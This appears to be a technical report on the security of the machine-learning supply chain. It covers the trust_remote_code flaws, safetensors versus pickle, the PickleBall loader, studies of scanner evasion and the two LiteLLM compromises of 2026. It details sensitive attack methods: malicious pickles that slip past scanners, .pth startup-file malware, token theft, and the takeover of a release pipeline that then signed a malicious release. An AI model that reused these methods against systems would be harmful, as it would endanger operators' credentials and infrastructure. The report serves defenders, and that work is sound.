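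In July 2026, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three more flaws in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. A milder flaw in Transformers followed in September. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) explains that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could download and save a repository's Python file before asking for consent. The library still refused to run the file without permission.

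Excluding that last one, eight flaws in three projects had let code bypass the setting by the end of July 2026. The design makes this mistake easy because each function has to pass the value of `trust_remote_code` on to the next, and a model with several parts, such as an image encoder and a language model, may load each part through a separate call. One developer who forgets to pass the value, or hardcodes it to make a test work, overrides the refusal for everyone who loads that kind of model. A single function that checks permission each time before the program runs downloaded code would be harder to bypass by accident.

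The record supports Pluto Security's conclusion that operators should treat loading a model as running code, whatever the settings are. Leaving the setting off is still worthwhile, because it would have closed one of the three entry points that ThreatRoundup lists for the fake Llama model in November.

### What safetensors covers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a replacement for pickled weights. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each array's name, shape, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers. To load a layer's weights, a program looks up their position in the header and copies them into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't include a function call in the file for the loader to run.

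An attacker could still exploit a mistake in the program that reads the file, just as one could exploit the missing memory checks in llama.cpp's RPC server. But the attacker would first have to find such a mistake, whereas a pickle reader calls functions by design. Kellas and colleagues note that safetensors has had independent security audits. They know of no dangerous operations in GGUF either, a format designed for fast loading that is popular for large language models.

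Safetensors protects only the weights. The Transformers flaw was in config.json, so an attacker could have exploited it even in a model with safetensors weights. Custom Python files in such a model could also run malicious code.

Many repositories also keep the old pickle file alongside the safetensors file. In the PickleBall study, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. An operator who sees a safetensors file can't assume that every program will load it instead of the pickle. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found other people's fine-tuned versions that included an extra pickle file of training settings. A server doesn't need that file to answer requests, so an operator can delete it.

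### Restricted loading and PickleBall

Some models are available only as pickle files. For these, PyTorch offers a restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, which allows a short list of functions needed to rebuild arrays and blocks everything else. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

The list is too short for some models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that the loader would reject. Library developers respond by turning the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading function, so users who follow Flair's instructions lose the protection without having decided to. The loader itself has also had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code despite the restriction. The flaw was disclosed in April 2025 and has since been fixed.

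Keeping the restriction limits operators of language models less. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested the loader on 3,000 of the most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face, and it rejected only 54.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single fixed list with a separate policy for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out what a legitimate model file would need. For example, a translation library might define a Translator class whose objects contain a Vocabulary and a Tensor. PickleBall starts with Translator and permits files to refer to it. It then looks up the types of everything a Translator contains, here Vocabulary and Tensor, and examines those the same way. If Tensor has a method that names a function for rebuilding it from a pickle, PickleBall permits files to call that function. The search ends when it finds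 no new classes.

The result is two lists, one of names that a file may refer to and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For Flair, the first has 1,186 entries and the second has 62. Python lets programs add data to an object at any time, so the source code does not show everything a legitimate file may contain. When PickleBall's loader reaches an unlisted name, it therefore inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many Flair models contain leftover training records that are not on the list, but the models still load and work because nothing uses those records.

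Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious models. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%) with the same output as an ordinary loader. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 benign models. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce a policy for each library, and enforcing the policy added about 2% to the loading time.

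The whole improvement comes from four libraries.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 | 157 | 157 | 155 |

PickleBall is therefore most useful to people who run speech, image or text-analysis models from libraries with unusual classes. Even among these, it rejected most of the YOLO models, partly because their files use inconsistent names for the same class. For the other 12 libraries, it did slightly worse than the loader already included in PyTorch.

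The perfect score on malicious models calls for some caution because 82 of the 84 came from collections that earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face, so they resemble attacks that people already knew how to detect. An attacker who studied a policy might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but don't rule it out. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis could process it.

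### What two studies found about scanners

A model scanner inspects a file and warns about dangerous content. Hugging Face runs several on uploaded models. To catch a malicious pickle, a scanner has to find the pickled data inside the model file and then recognize the harmful function. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested these two abilities separately on four scanners: the open-source PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own scanner, and an online service from the security company Protect AI.

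In their first test, Liu and colleagues traced how five frameworks get from opening a model file to unpickling its contents, and found 22 distinct loading paths. Model files are often archives containing other files, and the frameworks accept many variants to support old models. For each path, the researchers built malicious files with the most recognizable harmful call they could choose, so that a scanner would fail only if it could not find the data. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22 paths.

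The second test used ordinary pickle files, which every scanner can read, and varied the function that the files called. Liu and colleagues collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse from Python and three common libraries. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

They also found nine kinds of file that made scanners fail with an error. Seven of these got past all four scanners. A service that uses a scanner should treat an error as a failed check.

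The vendors' responses show why this is hard to repair:

- Protect AI acknowledged some of the reports, improved its online scanner and paid $6,000 in rewards. More than 40 further reports were waiting for review.
- The developers of Keras closed one loading path in version 3.9.0.
- TorchServe's developers considered the path through their model archives an intentional feature.
- NVIDIA closed one path in its NeMo toolkit and put off another for a year, because closing it would have made the application "unusable".

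NeMo also turns off PyTorch's restricted loading, as Flair does.

Pradhan and colleagues ran a larger study. They devised three kinds of attack, inserted each into 1,000 benign models, and tested five open-source tools on the modified models and on 3,000 untouched ones. Three of the tools were also in the PickleBall study, so the two studies can be compared.

| Tool | Missed, of 84 malicious (Kellas and colleagues) | Wrongly rejected, of 252 benign | Missed, of 3,000 malicious (Pradhan and colleagues) | Wrongly rejected, of 3,000 benign |
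|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| Fickling | not tested | not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | not tested | not tested |

ModelScan and PickleScan check models for functions on a blocklist. ModelScan did well on real-world malicious models but caught none of the new attacks. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors its system calls, which worked better on the new attacks than on the old ones. Fickling warns about any function that isn't on its approved list. It caught every attack but also flagged 94% of harmless models, so its warnings don't help users tell malicious models from harmless ones.

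Pradhan and colleagues report that their most successful attack evaded 63% of checks on average across five tools. Two of the tools missed every sample and one flagged nearly everything, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. They also uploaded samples to Hugging Face, where five scanners examined them. Hugging Face's own scanner marked two of the three kinds of sample as suspicious. The other four flagged none of the basic samples, and none of the five flagged the third kind.

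That third kind accounts for all 961 models that got past PyTorch's restricted loader. It works only if the victim has first installed a malicious Python package that comes with the model. Installing such a package usually gives the attacker access already, so the result is less damaging to restricted loading than it looks. (A later section covers detecting malicious packages.) The result does show that the loader relies on other installed software. Pradhan and colleagues wrote a patch that checks whether anyone has tampered with Python's standard modules. With the patch, the loader caught all 3,000 malicious models and rejected no additional benign ones. The other two kinds of attack require the user to turn restricted loading off.

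Their paper says that they would inform Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, the company that develops Fickling. It reports no responses.

### Why a clean scan is weaker evidence than a safe format

Pradhan and colleagues also ran their five tools on 57 malicious files from the study by Liu and colleagues. PickleScan detected seven and ModelScan none, although the attacks were already public. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 57 because it permits only a few functions and rejects all others, whether or not they are known to be dangerous.

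A clean scan means that one version of a scanner found nothing on its list in the parts of the file it could open. The list has to cover every harmful function in every library the victim might have installed, and new releases keep adding more. Attackers can also test their files against the open-source scanners before uploading them. Safetensors files don't need to be searched for harmful calls because the format cannot express them, and new attack techniques won't change that.

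Scanning pickles is still worthwhile. ModelScan recognized 75 of the 84 malicious models in the PickleBall study, and a warning is a good reason to reject a file from an unfamiliar publisher. But neither a clean scan nor popularity is a good reason to trust a file. Pluto Security cites a malicious repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, even though its malware worked only if people ran a script by hand.

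If a model is available only as a pickle, an operator can load it once in an isolated container with no credentials or network access, save the arrays as safetensors, and give the server only the new file. A person still needs to read the configuration and any Python code. Pluto recommends the same isolation for every model load, even when the model looks safe, so that malicious code that escapes detection has no cloud keys to steal and cannot send anything out.

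## LiteLLM, March 2026: malicious releases published with a stolen token

In December 2022 an outsider got malicious code into PyTorch's nightly builds, unfinished versions for developers who want the newest changes. The Linux builds depended on torchtriton, a compiler for GPU code that is unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton server. PyTorch distributed torchtriton from its own package index, and the outsider uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. The installer gave PyPI precedence, so it fetched the outsider's package (PyTorch, 2022).

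AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, calls this dependency confusion. It can happen whenever an installer looks for one package name in two places. For example, a company might keep a package called acme-billing on a private index. If the company's installer also searches PyPI, anyone who learns the name can upload their own acme-billing there without breaking into anything, and the installer may pick the wrong one.

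The fake torchtriton sent environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder to an external server. People who installed PyTorch's nightly build with pip between December 25 and 30 received it. The code ran only if a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

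In March 2026, attackers used the LiteLLM project's own credentials to upload two malicious versions of the model gateway to its PyPI page. Reserving package names doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker publishes under the real name.

### The attack on Trivy

Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their release pipelines, often on machines that also hold publishing credentials. A group called TeamPCP used Trivy to reach those credentials.

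Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the breach to an automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. The workflow ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the repository's own permissions, which let the attackers steal an access token. AVID's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised (CVE-2026-33634)* (2026) adds that Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials after disclosing the breach on March 1 but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. For a few days, the attackers could have used a still-valid old credential to copy the new ones. Aqua Security (2026) described its own early containment as incomplete.

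On March 19 the attackers published Trivy 0.69.4, which stole credentials from the machines that ran it. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about three hours. The attackers also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A tag is a label for one state of a project's source code, and anyone with enough access can move it to another. A pipeline that had used the same trivy-action tag for months could therefore have received malicious code that day. This exposure lasted about 12 hours.

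Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the group's attacks from Trivy to dozens of JavaScript packages, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, then to LiteLLM on March 24 and to telnyx, a package for telephone services, on March 27. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the malware in Trivy, the Checkmarx tool and LiteLLM encrypted stolen data with the same public key. Only someone with the matching private key could read that data, so the same people very probably ran all three attacks.

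### Where the token leaked

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy to look for vulnerable packages. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in that pipeline. Every step ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. That environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries, so Trivy, which only needed to read LiteLLM's code, could also read the token for publishing LiteLLM's releases. The pipeline also installed whatever version of Trivy was newest.

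Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 variables. Besides the token, these included passwords for production databases, keys to three cloud providers and API keys for the many AI services that LiteLLM connects to.

Snyk instead believes the compromised trivy-action took the token in GitHub Actions. But Snyk also writes that LiteLLM installed Trivy through apt, a Linux package installer, which does not involve trivy-action. Boost Security searched LiteLLM's GitHub workflows and found no use of trivy-action. The maintainers' own account, which places the leak in CircleCI, is therefore better supported.

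The CircleCI account has a gap. Boost Security inspected a sample of CircleCI logs from March 19 to March 24, and in every run apt had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. Datadog reports that the malicious build was also available through apt. Both findings could be correct, because the malicious build was available for only about three hours and the sample may have missed a run during that window. Boost Security thinks it more likely that a pipeline job or a developer's own computer downloaded the malicious build directly from GitHub or as a Docker image. Nobody has publicly identified the machine. Dholakia and Jaff call their account a "present understanding".

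### The file that ran whenever Python started

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The project's public GitHub repository contained neither the malicious code nor a tag for either version, so a developer who reviewed every change there would have seen nothing wrong.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server, and it ran when a program imported that file. Someone who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models might not have triggered it.

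Version 1.82.8 added a second trigger, a file named litellm_init.pth. Each time Python starts, it reads every .pth file in site-packages, the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files normally list extra folders for Python to search, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". Some tools use such lines to set themselves up before a program begins, and the attackers used one to start their malware.

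Once version 1.82.8 was installed, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program being run didn't use LiteLLM. Snyk gives pip and the helper programs inside code editors as examples. On a build machine, the malware could run during the build, before anyone started the finished program. Python's developers have acknowledged that startup files carry this risk, but according to Snyk they had not changed the feature.

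The official advisory, PyPA's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), describes the code as running when a program imports any module from the package. In fact, only some modules triggered it in 1.82.7, while in 1.82.8 it could run without any import from the package. An operator who relied on the advisory could have concluded that an installed but unused copy of 1.82.8 was harmless.

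Both versions carried the same malware. It searched for:

- SSH keys, Git credentials and the keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts
- environment variables and the .env files in which developers often keep API keys
- Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and private keys for web certificates
- command histories, VPN settings and cryptocurrency wallets

On Amazon's cloud, the malware also requested the contents of the secret-storage service, so keeping passwords out of local files was not enough to protect them. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address the attackers had registered the day before to resemble LiteLLM's own. It then tried to install a background program that would regularly check another server for more code to run. If it found a Kubernetes token, it read all the secrets it could in the cluster and tried to install the same program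 on every machine in it.

The environment variables and .env files matter most on a machine running a model gateway, because they commonly hold the company's API keys for its AI providers.

Snyk writes that pip's hash checks would not have stopped the installation, even with the option that requires a hash for every package. The malicious file was part of the published release, so its hash matched the one PyPI listed. This applies to users who took the hash from the malicious release. If a project had already recorded the hash of version 1.82.6, pip would have rejected 1.82.8 because its contents were different.

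### How a bug in the malware exposed it

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, unintentionally installed LiteLLM that morning when McMahon's code editor, Cursor, started a plugin that listed it as a dependency. The plugin set no upper limit on the LiteLLM version, so the installer fetched 1.82.8, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier. FutureSearch's main project was safe because it used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and allowed only versions below 1.77.3.

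The malware began by starting a second copy of Python. That copy also read litellm_init.pth as it started, so it launched a third, and the copies multiplied until the laptop froze. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware, since the attackers would have wanted to go unnoticed. Version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so it didn't have the bug. If the attackers had released only that version, the theft might have gone on longer.

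FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's investigation, which relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. McMahon had seen about 11,000 Python processes before switching the laptop off. Claude at first attributed them to its own sessions and ruled out malware. McMahon kept asking, and 27 minutes into the investigation Claude found the startup file inside the LiteLLM package. McMahon then had Claude download a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated container. This confirmed that the malicious version was still available, and McMahon emailed PyPI's security team.

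The forced shutdown had interrupted the malware while it was installing its background program, leaving an empty file. But McMahon had to assume that the credentials had already been stolen. Later that day, reopening Cursor triggered the malicious package a second time, so McMahon had to recheck the cleanup.

| Time on March 24 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | The attackers upload 1.82.8 |
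| 10:58 | McMahon's editor installs 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the laptop to shut down |
| 11:48 | A GitHub user opens a public warning on LiteLLM's issue page |
| 11:58 | McMahon reports the package to PyPI |
| 12:49 | The attackers close the public warning |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| 15:27 | PyPI offers LiteLLM again without the two versions |

The attackers could close the warning because they also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account. They buried the discussion in meaningless comments. Boost Security counted 293 of these among the 334 comments on the page, most of them thanks for a helpful answer. They came from 123 accounts, many of them years old and apparently stolen from real developers. At least 72% of those accounts had also posted in the public discussion of the Trivy attack.

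At one o'clock, LiteLLM's issue page showed the report as closed, apparently by the head of the company. A project's own page is unreliable for security warnings while an attacker controls the maintainer's account, though it is normally the best place to look. Users started a second discussion on GitHub and spread the news on Reddit and Hacker News.

### How long the packages were available, and how many people installed them

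Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while Snyk puts it at about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload to the quarantine, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI runs the index and quarantined the releases. Its time for the first report also matches McMahon's email at 11:58. The 40-minute figure can't be right if it starts at the upload, since McMahon downloaded the malicious version from PyPI well over an hour later. An operator who installed LiteLLM at noon might have read "about 40 minutes" and wrongly felt safe. However, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told everyone who had installed or upgraded LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, which was a sensible margin.

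The download counts differ too. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000, but it refers to "a compromised version", so its figure may cover only one of the two.

Neither number is a count of victims. Automated builds inflate both, as they did for Transformers, and some downloads would have come from researchers and scanning services. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 did not run until a program imported the gateway code. But a single download could end up in a container image that a company then ran on hundreds of machines. No source has published a reliable count of the machines or organizations that lost credentials.

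Snyk lists ten projects under "confirmed impact", including MLflow, DSPy and CrewAI. It cites issues or changes that their developers filed that day to avoid the two versions. These filings show that the projects depended on LiteLLM, but not that their developers had installed either version.

PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 over the whole exposure period, and the malicious downloads were 46% of that. The estimate depends heavily on the usual rate, and using Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day would lower the share to about a third. Even so, many installations accepted a release that was less than three hours old.

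Anyone who had installed either version had to do more than upgrade LiteLLM. Datadog advises treating every credential the affected machine could reach as stolen, replacing them all, and rebuilding important systems from clean images. If the machine could publish software, its owner also had to check recent releases for planted code, because the attackers had got into LiteLLM with credentials stolen in the same way.

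### Why users of the official Docker image escaped

LiteLLM reported that customers running its official Docker image for the gateway were not affected. The image's build pins each dependency in requirements.txt and did not use the malicious PyPI packages. A container started from the image on March 24 ran code that LiteLLM had put in the image earlier.

People who built their own images had no such protection. If their build instructions installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version, an image built during the attack contained the malware, even after PyPI removed the packages.

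Users of the official Docker image were also protected because the attackers targeted the PyPI package rather than the image. The credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same CircleCI environment as the PyPI token. If the attackers had also taken those credentials and uploaded a malicious image, the pinned versions in requirements.txt would not have protected users, because an attacker who replaces the whole image can ignore its build instructions.

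At 12:58 the attackers also used Dholakia's account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several appeared to hold settings for business customers' production systems, according to Boost Security, which advised those customers to replace any credentials stored there. LiteLLM's assurance about the Docker image applied to the malware, not to this leak.

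### The release pipeline LiteLLM built afterwards

LiteLLM stopped publishing for a week. It replaced its keys and maintainer accounts, deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code, and hired the security firms Veria Labs and Google's Mandiant to investigate. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko report that it also pinned Trivy to version 0.69.3.

The maintainers then audited earlier releases and found them clean. They searched each one for known traces of the malware and compared the published package with the source code on GitHub. The comparison is more useful because it can reveal malicious code that nobody has seen before. It would have exposed 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, whose malicious code was never in the GitHub source.

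The first release from the new pipeline, version 1.83.0, came out on March 30. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that tests and security scans now run in isolated environments and that a separate repository handles releases. A malicious scanner could still read whatever is in its own environment, but the publishing credentials should no longer be there.

The second change was a move to Trusted Publishing, PyPI's replacement for permanent tokens. A stolen permanent token works until somebody revokes it. With Trusted Publishing, a project's maintainers register the repository and workflow that may publish its releases. When that workflow runs, the build service sends PyPI a signed statement identifying the workflow. If the statement matches the registration, PyPI issues a token that soon expires. PyPI notes that a thief would have to use such a token immediately.

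Short-lived tokens would have helped no matter how the token leaked in March, because an expired token would have been useless to the attackers. Isolating the pipeline's stages protects a token only against leaks from the pipeline, so it would not have helped if the attackers took the token from a developer's laptop, which Boost Security considers possible.

LiteLLM also made it easier to check where a release came from. It signs its Docker images with Cosign and prevents anyone from moving a published Docker tag to a different image. For Python packages, Trusted Publishing supports provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source and pipeline produced a package. Attestations protect only users who check them, but a user who required one from LiteLLM's normal pipeline would have rejected both malicious versions, because they came from outside it. At the launch, Dholakia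 listed fuller provenance, following the SLSA standard for secure builds, as future work.

In *April Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer reported that the isolated environments were part of the current release process. They also set out what each release label should mean, reserving "stable" for versions that had gone through seven days of production testing. An operator who installs only stable versions would therefore avoid most malicious releases that others discover within hours.

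By May, LiteLLM required an automated security scan of every proposed change, but said that false alarms would never block a change. One of the scanning tools, zizmor, checks build workflows for unsafe settings. LiteLLM had not yet added it to the separate release repository, where an unsafe setting would now be most dangerous.

The new design made a stolen token much less useful but made the pipeline a more valuable target. Users cannot tell from an attestation whether an attacker controls the pipeline. For example, on October 21, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release (LiteLLM, 2026).

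## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious release signed by the official pipeline

On October 21, attackers whom nobody has publicly identified took control of LiteLLM's release pipeline. They used it to build version 1.107.0 from their code, sign the container images and publish everything under LiteLLM's name. In March, attackers had used a stolen token to upload two versions of LiteLLM without going through the pipeline. LiteLLM then added signatures and short-lived publishing credentials so that users could recognize a genuine release, but version 1.107.0 passed those checks.

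### What each check proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. Suppose the maintainer of a calendar package signs version 2.0 with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that file. The check fails if somebody later changes even one character of the file, but it still succeeds if a thief signs a malicious file with the stolen key, or if the maintainer signs one without knowing it is malicious.

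Cosign is an open-source tool for signing container images. LiteLLM at first signed its images using a stored private key. Cosign also has a keyless mode, in which the build service confirms which workflow is running. A public signing service called Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that names the workflow. A keyless signature shows which workflow signed the image, and there is no permanent key to steal.

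After March, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, under which PyPI accepts uploads only from the registered workflow. PyPI does not check who started the workflow or what code it built.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting and documenting builds. It defines build provenance, a signed record of how a file was built. For the calendar package, the record might show that GitHub's build service ran the release workflow from a particular commit and produced a file with a particular hash. At the standard's higher levels, the build service has to create this record itself, so that a project's own build steps can't forge it.

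| Check | What a successful check proves | How an attacker could still pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with a stored key | The key's holder signed exactly this file | Steal the key, or control a pipeline that uses it |
| Keyless cosign signature | A named workflow signed exactly this image | Control the workflow |
| Trusted Publishing | The registered workflow uploaded this package | Control the workflow |
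| SLSA build provenance | A named build service and workflow produced this file | Control the workflow, or change an input that the record leaves out |

None of these checks proves that the code is harmless or that the people who started the build were authorized to do so. When Dholakia announced the new pipeline in the spring, the stated purpose of signing and provenance was to let users verify that a release "came from us", and version 1.107.0 did come from LiteLLM's pipeline.

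### An exposed key and an over-privileged token

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), co-written by LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen, traces the attack back to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes on GitHub.

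LiteLLM quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and identified the keys it needed to revoke, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit removes it from a repository's visible history but not from copies other people have already made, and GitHub often keeps the old commit available to anyone who knows its address. The master key still worked 136 days later, on October 10, when the attackers used it to get into the Agent Platform.

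The platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person reviews before merging. LiteLLM had given it a GitHub command-line token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization, so anyone with the token had the owner's powers over every repository. A dedicated account with permission to propose changes in a few repositories would have been enough.

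Two-factor authentication did not help. GitHub normally asks owners to authenticate again before sensitive changes, but according to Wang it does not require this for changes made with command-line tokens, which represent a login that has already passed the second check.

The attackers collected more tokens that evening. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that they added commits to temporary branches of two LiteLLM repositories between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC. The commits started two build jobs that sent stored secrets to an outside address, and the attackers deleted the records of both minutes later. The secrets included the command-line tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attackers also got into several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for API keys to AI providers.

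This theft shows a gap in the changes LiteLLM made after March. Its pipeline no longer needed a permanent PyPI token, so the attackers could not steal one and upload a package themselves. But build jobs could still access engineers' personal tokens, and someone with one of those tokens could send commands to the pipeline that was allowed to publish.

Early reports explain the first theft differently. On October 21, LiteLLM believed the attackers had found a GitHub token in the logs of one of its own internet-facing servers. Park (2026) records this theory in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, and notes that the investigation was still open. Wang's account replaced the theory two days later.

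### How the attackers got the release approved

LiteLLM's release workflow is in a separate repository, project-releaser. The workflow fetches LiteLLM's source code, builds it and publishes the result. The attackers first proposed a change to make the workflow fetch the code from somewhere else, but they could not get it approved because LiteLLM had tightly restricted approvals in project-releaser. They then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change themselves. After that, the workflow fetched its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository the attackers had set up, instead of LiteLLM's real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen.

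The release still needed approval. Normally, an authorized engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account approves it. That account is locked to a physical device in the company's office, so a remote attacker could not use it with only a stolen token. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases and to get bug fixes into older versions. Any engineer could now approve a release that another engineer had started. The attackers started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

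A two-person rule protects a project only if an attacker is unlikely to obtain both people's credentials at once. The attackers found both engineers' tokens by the same method on the same evening. GitHub checked that two accounts had taken part, but neither engineer had seen the release.

The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule, and believes the attackers used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the audit logs. Removing the device check would have added another conspicuous entry to those logs, so keeping it would at least have improved the chances of detection. A rule can fully withstand a stolen owner's token only if a system outside the owner's control enforces it.

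The times below come from Wang, The Hacker News and Park.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 27 | LiteLLM exposes the master key |
| October 10 | The attackers use the key and take the owner's GitHub token |
| October 10, 22:11 | The attackers start the jobs that collect the engineers' tokens |
| October 21, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attackers override the branch protection and redirect the pipeline |
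| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The attackers begin deleting the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines 1.107.0 |
| 13:51 | The exposure ends on GitHub's container registry |
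| 14:20 | The exposure ends on Docker Hub |

Machluf's report came about 26 minutes after the upload to PyPI, compared with 79 minutes for the first report in March. The time from report to quarantine hardly changed, at 77 minutes in October and 73 in March. The release came out at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images.

The best opportunity to stop the attack came 91 minutes before the package reached PyPI, when the attackers began overriding the protection on the release repository. Turning off that protection is a rare and obvious change, and an alert that woke someone at LiteLLM might have prevented the release.

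### Official container images carried the malware this time

Pinned dependencies protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March, but they gave no protection in October because the pipeline built the images from the attackers' copy of LiteLLM itself.

| Source | Affected files | Exposure on October 21 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven installable builds of 1.107.0 | 11:39 to 13:23 |
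| Docker Hub | Tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable | 11:46 to 14:20 |
| GitHub's container registry | The same four tags on three LiteLLM images | 11:46 to 13:51 |

The list of tags matters because many operators never choose a version number. A tag such as `latest` is a movable label, and the pipeline moved it to the malicious image. By default, Kubernetes checks for a new image whenever it starts a container tagged `latest`, so a routine restart at noon could have installed the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade.

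Operators who had chosen `main-stable` out of caution were no safer. In April, LiteLLM had reserved the word "stable" for versions with seven days of production testing, but the malicious image got the `main-stable` tag within minutes of its creation. The attackers could ignore the testing policy because they controlled the pipeline that applied the tag.

LiteLLM had also made its version tags immutable on Docker Hub, so nobody could replace the image behind an existing version. This protected users who had pinned 1.106.2, but the attackers used a new tag, `v1.107.0`, so they did not have to replace an existing image.

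LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends a stronger form of pinning, which identifies an image by its digest, a hash of its contents. An operator who had pinned an earlier image's digest would have kept running that image regardless of any changes to the tags. The guide also advises against using `latest` in production and describes `main-stable` as deprecated, although LiteLLM still updates it for compatibility.

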